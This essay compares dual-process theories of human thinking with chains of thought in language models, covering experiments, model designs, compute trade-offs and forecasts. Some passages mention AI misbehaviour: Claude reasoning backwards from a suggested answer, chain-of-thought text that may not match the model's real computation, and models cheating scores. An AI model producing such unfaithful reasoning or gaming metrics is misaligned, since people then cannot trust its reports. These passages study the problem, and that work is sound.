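Supporters of the two-system view draw their best evidence from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In three experiments from 1983, people accepted 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 71% of invalid ones with believable conclusions, so both logic and belief mattered. When later researchers hurried people or gave them something to remember at the same time, logic had less influence on their answers and belief had more. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both influences should have weakened.

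In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson wrote that a two-process theory needs only one feature that distinguishes the two types of thinking. Melnikoff and Bargh answered the same year, in *The Insidious Number Two*, that a feature that isn't associated with any others can't predict anything. They also collected passages in which all of these researchers except Thompson continued to describe Type 1 thinking as fast and undemanding.

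Melnikoff and Bargh are right that a theory with only one isolated feature makes no predictions, but the 2013 version does. For instance, it predicts, and experiments have found, that more intelligent people do better on the abstract Wason card task, and that most of this advantage disappears when a realistic rule makes the answer easy to find.

Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its reliance on working memory. By that definition, a chain of thought is the best candidate for Type 2 processing in a model, because it stores results that later steps need. Computation within a single forward pass is harder to classify. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude identified Texas and then Austin in one forward pass, so it also used an intermediate result. Whether this counts as Type 2 depends on whether a network's internal activity is a kind of working memory, and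 the definition doesn't settle that because it was written for the limited working memory of humans.

### One process with easier and harder rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think that a single kind of process can explain both intuition and deliberation, because both apply rules. When people judge an argument, one rule may lead them to accept believable conclusions and another to accept conclusions that follow from the premises. A conflict between the two rules doesn't show that they come from different kinds of thinking. A supporter of this view could explain the effect of time pressure by saying that people fall back on an easier rule when they can't use a harder one.

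Evans and Stanovich agree that both kinds of thinking follow rules in some sense, but deny that this makes them the same process. They cite brain scans in which different regions were active when people followed logic than when they followed belief. They also note that people who reason correctly can usually explain how, but say they know of nobody who explained a wrong answer by citing belief bias. The scans seem less decisive than Evans and Stanovich suggest, since applying two rules of the same kind could also activate different regions.

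Something like the single-process view is true of language models, since the same weights produce both immediate answers and chains of thought. The difference is that a chain of thought gives the model written steps to build on.

*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues that deliberation consists largely of automatic steps joined through working memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 may know at once that 10 × 24 is 240, and need Type 2 processing mainly to remember 240 and choose the next step. If so, the same kind of step can produce both intuition and deliberation, depending on whether memory connects the steps. This is probably the version of the two-system theory that best fits a chain of thought.

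### Right the first time

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich hold that intuition supplies a first answer, which deliberation may then correct. If so, when a problem has a tempting wrong answer, people who get it right should usually have thought of the wrong answer first. Bago and De Neys tested this by asking 419 people to answer each problem twice, first with the first answer that came to mind and then after as much thought as they wanted.

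In one kind of problem, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a member picked at random is strong. People had to say which the person was more likely to be. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{boxer} \mid \text{strong})}{P(\text{engineer} \mid \text{strong})} = \frac{5}{995} \times \frac{P(\text{strong} \mid \text{boxer})}{P(\text{strong} \mid \text{engineer})}$$

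so "boxer" is the better answer only if "strong" fits boxers more than 199 times as often as engineers. The other problems were arguments whose logic conflicted with the believability of the conclusion.

Four experiments used different ways to keep the first answer intuitive. One had a deadline of 3 seconds, roughly the time another group had needed just to read the problem and click. Another made people remember a pattern of four dots in a 3-by-3 grid. The table shows how many of the answers that ended up correct had been correct from the start:

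| Limit on the first answer | Number problems | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be quick | 74% | 84% |
| 3-second deadline | 69% | 88% |
| Dots to remember | 79% | 86% |
| Deadline and dots | 76% | 92% |
| All experiments | 75% | 88% |

In the experiment with both limits, people also had to remember the dots while giving their second answer, which may have discouraged corrections. But the results were similar when the second answer had no limits.

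However, intuition wasn't usually right. Even after thinking, people solved only 40% of the number problems and 48% of the arguments, and most often they were wrong both before and after thinking. When people did reach the right answer, they had usually given it before thinking.

Some of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses, because each problem had only two options. Bago and De Neys also gave people easier versions in which the tempting answer was correct, and the first answers to these were right 92% of the time for number problems and 77% for arguments. If every mistake on the easy versions came from guessing, and people guessed equally often on the hard ones, guessing could explain about a quarter of the correct first answers to the hard number problems and half of those to the hard arguments. The result for number problems is therefore more secure, and about 60% of people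 also showed the same pattern on every hard number problem they answered. But people could solve those problems just by picking the bigger group, which requires only a fairly modest kind of logical intuition.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports that later studies found the same pattern with the bat-and-ball problem. People who settled on 5 cents had often given that answer immediately. The crossed-out answers Frederick reported show that some people do correct themselves, but he didn't say how many.

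De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule out the possibility that people deliberated a little within 3 seconds, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds deliberation takes. But deliberation does seem to add less than the older theory implied. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of these problems only from 62% to 52%.

ChatGPT-4 still solved most bat-and-ball-type problems when it had to be brief. This is less surprising if correct reasoning can itself become intuitive, rather than always requiring System 2.

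### How doubt starts and stops deliberation

The older theory also doesn't easily explain why people start to deliberate. It often describes System 2 as detecting conflicts between an intuition and the deliberate answer. But a person can't detect such a conflict without first deliberating to reach that answer.

De Neys's solution is that the conflict is between two intuitions. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are their strengths, from 0 to 1, a person's uncertainty could be

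$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

Deliberation begins when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and three people read the bat-and-ball problem. (The numbers are invented.)

- Ann's intuition for 10 cents has a strength of 0.9, and her intuition for 5 cents has a strength of 0.3. Her uncertainty is 0.4, so she answers 10 cents with only a slight doubt.
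- Ben's strengths are 0.9 and 0.7, so his uncertainty is 0.8 and he starts to think. He finds that 10 cents would make the total $1.20. The strength of that intuition drops to 0.2, his uncertainty falls to 0.5, and he stops and answers 5 cents.
- Cara's strengths are 0.2 and 0.9. Her uncertainty is 0.3, and she answers 5 cents straight away.

Most people have no strong intuition for any exact answer to 17 × 24, so *U* is close to 1 and they have to work it out. Deliberation can also increase doubt. If Ben had looked for a reason to believe 10 cents and merely failed to find one, his two intuitions might have become closer in strength, and he would have thought for longer.

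De Neys thinks correct intuitions like Cara's come mostly from practice, such as the years of school fractions that make ratios feel obvious. The same process lets children stop counting when they add. The formula is only a sketch, and it treats two strong intuitions the same as two weak ones. The Psychologist reports that in Bago and De Neys's experiments, people who were less confident in their first answer tended to reflect for longer and were more likely to change it, which fits the formula.

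In August 2026, Jérémie Beucler and De Neys gave further evidence in *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, an article for the Behavioural Public Policy Blog. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most said two, although the Ark was Noah's. These people were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even when they had to answer by a strict deadline while remembering something else. So they seem to have had some sense of the mistake before they had time to deliberate.

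Beucler and De Neys also combined many earlier studies and found that longer thinking mostly helped people who weren't very biased to begin with. The most biased people corrected few of their errors however long they took. De Neys's model may explain this, because in it people can use deliberation to defend a strong intuition as well as to test it. Claude did something similar when it worked backwards from a suggested answer to find a cosine that would fit.

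Dang and colleagues found that reasoning models think for longer when their reasoning conflicts with a first impression. In this model of human thinking, the person who says 10 cents and stops may simply feel too little conflict to do the same, as Ann does. Someone like Ben behaves more like the reasoning models.

In a language model, the nearest thing to a high *U* is low confidence in the top answer, but this doesn't determine whether an ordinary model starts thinking.

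## What have the comparisons predicted or built, and where did they mislead?

An ordinary language model doesn't start and stop deliberating according to its own uncertainty, as people do in De Neys's account, so developers had to find another way to choose between answering at once and thinking first, and several took ideas from psychology. A good test of how useful the comparisons are is how well these designs worked and whether forecasts based on the same comparisons came true.

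### One network or two?

OpenAI's o1 was a separate model from GPT-4o, but in February 2025 Anthropic released a single model that could either answer almost instantly or think first. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) justifies this by saying that humans "use a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection". Programmers could limit how long the model thought, up to 128,000 tokens. Thinking cost $15 per million tokens, the same as the rest of the answer.

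The brain can just as easily be used to argue for two networks. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, cite evidence that deliberate control and habit depend on partly different brain regions. They suspected that a single network cannot easily do both jobs, so they tested a pair. The first network processes the prompt as usual. The second takes the first one's internal activity as input and returns 16 lists of numbers. The first network then continues the text with these lists as extra input.

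The researchers built the pairs from small versions of GPT-2 and Qwen-3. For comparison, they trained single networks on the same text and gave some of those networks 16 adjustable inputs in place of the messages. The table shows average accuracy on five standard tests.

| Design | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, more pretraining | 47.5% | 40.7% |
| One network with 16 extra inputs | 48.1% | 40.7% |
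| Two networks, only the second trained | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Two networks trained together | 48.5% | 49.4% |

With GPT-2, the second network hardly helped. The gain with Qwen-3 was large, but the extra pretraining had made the single Qwen-3 network worse than it was originally, and the pair had about twice as many weights. When Coda-Forno and colleagues gave a single network as many weights as the pair, it outperformed the pair.

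The pair was also at best slightly ahead on reasoning tasks. In one, the model had to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). Every design got much worse as the problems used more numbers, and adding more messages did little to help. The messages overlapped a lot, which suggests that the second network hadn't developed a specialised role. Forcing the messages to specialise helped on number puzzles but made the model worse at ordinary language.

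Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, used two-system theory to redesign a single network's training. For each question, the model first answers within a strict token limit. It then judges whether that answer is right, thinks longer to improve it, and condenses the improved solution into precise steps. This raised average accuracy from 25.6% to 27.3% for one small model and from 45.9% to 51.0% for another. Using only its fast stage, the first model scored 25.2% with fewer than 1,000 tokens.

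These gains are useful, but Chung and colleagues go further and conclude that intuition and deliberation are distinct systems, which is hard to accept when the same weights did both jobs. The fast stage also had a thousand tokens, enough to write out the working for 17 × 24 many times, so it was closer to brief deliberation than to an immediate answer.

Shim and colleagues, who gave models a bonus for short correct reasoning, call two-system theory a "conceptual lens" for their work. They also made the model skip thinking on about half of its training attempts, so that it could learn when thinking was unnecessary. Adding this fast mode cut the tokens used per answer from 1,652 to 1,052, but made the model slightly less accurate on school maths problems. It got at least one of three attempts right 85.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% without the fast mode.

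### Did developers need the psychology?

Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, tells the history of reasoning models with very little psychology, as a series of methods that don't depend on the mind having two systems. His Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), start with programs that play poker and Go, then turn to language models. In 2022, researchers found that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers. Another early method was to generate many answers to the same problem and keep the most common one. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, though the benefit levelled off before 100 answers. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came next.

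Psychology helped researchers choose goals. Karpathy wanted a model that could spend half an hour on a question, and Bengio wanted networks that could reason step by step, years before either existed. Anthony and colleagues also used the two systems of thought, intuition and deliberation, to explain why a fast network and a slow search should train each other.

The comparison with the brain was less help in choosing between designs, since Anthropic and Coda-Forno's group drew opposite lessons from it. It can also distract from methods that no person could use, such as writing several fixes for the same bug with no knowledge of the other versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 63.7% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each. Anthropic raised this to 70.3% by having the model make several attempts in parallel, discarding any that broke existing tests, and using a second model to pick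 the best of the rest.

### Trading training for thinking time

The comparisons with practice and deliberation suggest one prediction that researchers can measure. A practised person usually needs less thought to match a beginner who thinks for a long time, so more training should let a program do equally well with less deliberation.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this with Hex, the board game Anthony and colleagues had used. He trained about 200 networks and had some of them play with searches of different sizes, from a single position to 512. For programs of equal strength, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation during play. As a formula, this is approximately

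$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{training}}^{-1.18}$$

because 10 to the power of 1.18 is about 15. The trade stops once the search is down to a single position, since there is nothing left to cut.

This rate makes it possible to work out when extra training is worth paying for. Suppose training costs *C* and all the thinking the program will ever do costs *M*. Training ten times as much adds 9*C* to the bill and saves 14/15 of *M*, so it pays when

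$$\tfrac{14}{15}M > 9C, \quad \text{or} \quad M > 9.6\,C$$

A program that will play millions of games should train more, and one built for a single important match should think more.

The result surprised Jones. He had expected thinking to need much less compute than training, because a search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play across every position the program might meet. This is again the distinction between iterative and amortised inference.

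By 2015, the annual computer poker competition had become a contest to build bigger models. That year, Brown's team at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands, and its program lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Brown then focused on having the program plan during each hand, and in 2017 its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go with its search but not without it.

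The value of thinking relative to model size isn't the same everywhere. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes on a 2025 interview with Brown, puts the value of thinking at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the same increase in model size. It adds that this became possible only after GPT-4, which fits Hanna and Corrado's theory that thinking helps only when a model already has something useful to think with. Similarly, a person who has just learned the rules of chess doesn't gain much from an hour's thought.

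More recent work asks how to train a model if its developer already knows how it will be used. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered models that make several attempts at each problem. With *N* weights, *D* training tokens and *k* attempts, their formula for the error is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

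Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* calculations, and each token of an answer takes about 2*N* per attempt. A model with 700 million weights can make 100 attempts with the same number of calculations that a model with 70 billion weights uses for one answer. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to over 100 small models.

A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Roberts and colleagues found that developers who plan to let a model attempt each problem several times should train a much smaller model on far more tokens per weight. This held across eight kinds of task and after supervised fine-tuning. But they tested only models with fewer than a billion weights, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, whereas in practice someone or something has to recognise the right attempt.

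How well it can do so matters a lot. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a program produces several candidate answers and a grader picks one. Generating more candidates is a better use of resources than more training when the grader is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Anyone relying on the human comparison would probably guess the reverse, since people think longest about their hardest problems. The result makes sense for repeated attempts, though, because if a task is too hard, even a perfect grader will have no good candidates to choose from. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also warns that the gains from thinking time depend on the task and on how the model searches and checks.

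AI models have come to spend much longer thinking. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. By 2026, systems built around models were working for days or weeks.

### The claim that models have only System 1

Karpathy said in 2023 that language models had only System 1, and he treated this as a reason to build something better. Others, most persistently Kambhampati, treated it as a limit. In 2024 Kambhampati and his colleagues described language models as a giant System 1 and argued that they couldn't plan, or check plans, by themselves. They thought a model could still be useful for suggesting plans for a separate program to check.

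The forecast was that making language models bigger would not enable them to plan. Kambhampati's group tested this by asking models to work out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In one version, the group disguised the names of the objects and actions, and no language model before o1 solved even 5% of those problems. But when the group tested o1-preview in September 2024, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

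Results in mathematics then settled the broader question of whether models can reason, because nobody could achieve them without reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, then reached hundreds of important results that experts had spent decades on. That autumn an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

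The original argument failed at its second step. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that a model's immediate answers resembled System 1, but that describes only one way of using a model, and the same weights can do much more with a chain of thought.

Kambhampati was partly right. He had insisted that a model needs an external check on its plans, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers provides one during training. In 2025 he and his colleagues explained reasoning models in roughly this way, saying that training builds the checker's verdicts into the model that makes the suggestions. The mathematical results also don't refute his objection to calling the intermediate text "reasoning", because a correct proof doesn't show how closely the text before it matched the computation that produced the proof.

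The proofs are also consistent with Mitchell's view of AI as an alien intelligence. According to Quanta Magazine, she thinks researchers don't yet have adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and she offers six principles for measuring it better. A proof is unusually good evidence of ability because a program that checks proofs can't give away the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners did. Most of the work people want from AI has no such checker, so her warning about careless testing still applies to it.

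Toby Ord wrote in 2026 that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both are probably right, but Ord's claim is much narrower than the claim that language models can't reason.

### Will models need to learn on the job?

Comparisons with people have also shaped forecasts about AI at work. In their early 2026 interview, Amodei and Patel mostly agreed about what models could do but disagreed about whether it mattered that the models didn't learn on the job.

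Amodei thinks training falls between evolution and a lifetime of learning. If so, a model starts a job with more knowledge than any employee and only needs to learn the details of the job from its prompt. He said learning from a prompt is like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived, and that a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human learning. That seems about right for reading, since a million tokens is around 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

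Patel compared models with his video editors, who learn over six months what his audience likes and which trade-offs he prefers. When he asked a model to find the best clips in a transcript, it did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he had no way to help it improve over time as he would with an employee. By the estimate above, six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 20 million tokens, and a video editor learns from much more than text.

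Amodei answered that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read all their code at the start. Patel thought programming was a special case, since so much of what a programmer has to know is already in the code. His reply is strong because in many other jobs nobody has written down the equivalent knowledge, as with the nurses whose cues weren't in the medical literature.

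The comparisons led to different forecasts. Amodei thought existing methods might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and could bring in trillions of dollars even if they weren't. He guessed that AI could do the editor's job in one to three years. Patel doubted that AI would change the world much without learning on the job.

Training a deployed model a little every day works less well than it does for people. A video editor who learns Patel's preferences doesn't usually forget how to do arithmetic. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, discussed the problem with Patel and two other researchers. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the discussion, O'Neill said that models start to lose earlier abilities after hundreds of small updates by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights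 much less, so it preserves old abilities better but can't add much new knowledge.

Elicit's *Against RL*, a post from a company that builds AI research tools, offers a helpful way to describe what is missing. It applies the labels System 1 and System 2 separately to answering and to learning:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | An immediate answer | A chain of thought |
| Learning | A small change to the weights, by a fixed rule | Working out what a case should teach, and what it shouldn't |

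Reinforcement learning belongs in the lower left, even when it trains a model to deliberate. The post describes a new product feature that few people use. Its maker would ask whether the design was poor, whether anybody had wanted the feature, and whether performance had dropped after testing, and could learn a great deal from this one failure. A reward of 0 would only make everything a model had done slightly less likely. Elicit thinks developers need to find a method for the lower right, but admits it isn't clear what that would be.

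In November 2026 Patel announced that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". He still thinks that learning on the job matters and that models can't do it, but he has changed his view of AI research, which he now sees as a lot like the mathematics that models are good at. Laboratories can check whether a new training method lowers the loss, and they don't much care whether anyone understands why. He thinks that if AI automates that research, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and models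 would get the missing abilities that way.

Patel kept his comparison with human workers but reversed the forecast he had drawn from it. He had assumed that a system must learn the way a person does before it can have a large effect, and he now thinks that a narrower system could help invent that way of learning. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good scores already exist, such as the pretraining loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. His reply is convincing for pretraining but less so for the editor's job, where taste is most of what the employee has to learn.

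### Misplaced trust and misleading tests

A "thinking" label on a stretch of text could lead users to trust the answer more than they should. There is good evidence that explanations have this effect. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

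Both studies tested explanations that came with an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about a chain of thought that a user watches as the model writes it. A user could also catch a mistake by reading the text. But the result about length is worrying for reasoning models, because they can write thousands of tokens, and the text can look sensible even when it has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking from the start, while treating it as an open question whether a model's reasoning is trustworthy.

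Confusing a training stage with a mode of use can do more serious harm. People tend to think that training fixes a model's ability, like a graduate's qualifications. On that assumption, one safety test per model is enough. If the model can't help to build a biological weapon during the test, testers conclude that it lacks the ability.

This inference is wrong because the result also depends on how much thinking the testers paid for. Brown says that developers usually run such tests for less than $100, while a government that wanted to misuse a model could easily spend $10 million. As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds on 10% of dangerous tasks with a budget of $100, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 8 percentage points. With $10 million, which is five tenfold increases, the model would succeed on 50% of them with no change to its weights.

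Brown recommends plotting scores against the computation or time spent and extrapolating to larger budgets. He thinks this would also give developers early warning, because a capability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. Extrapolating gets harder as models work longer, and he points out that the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month.
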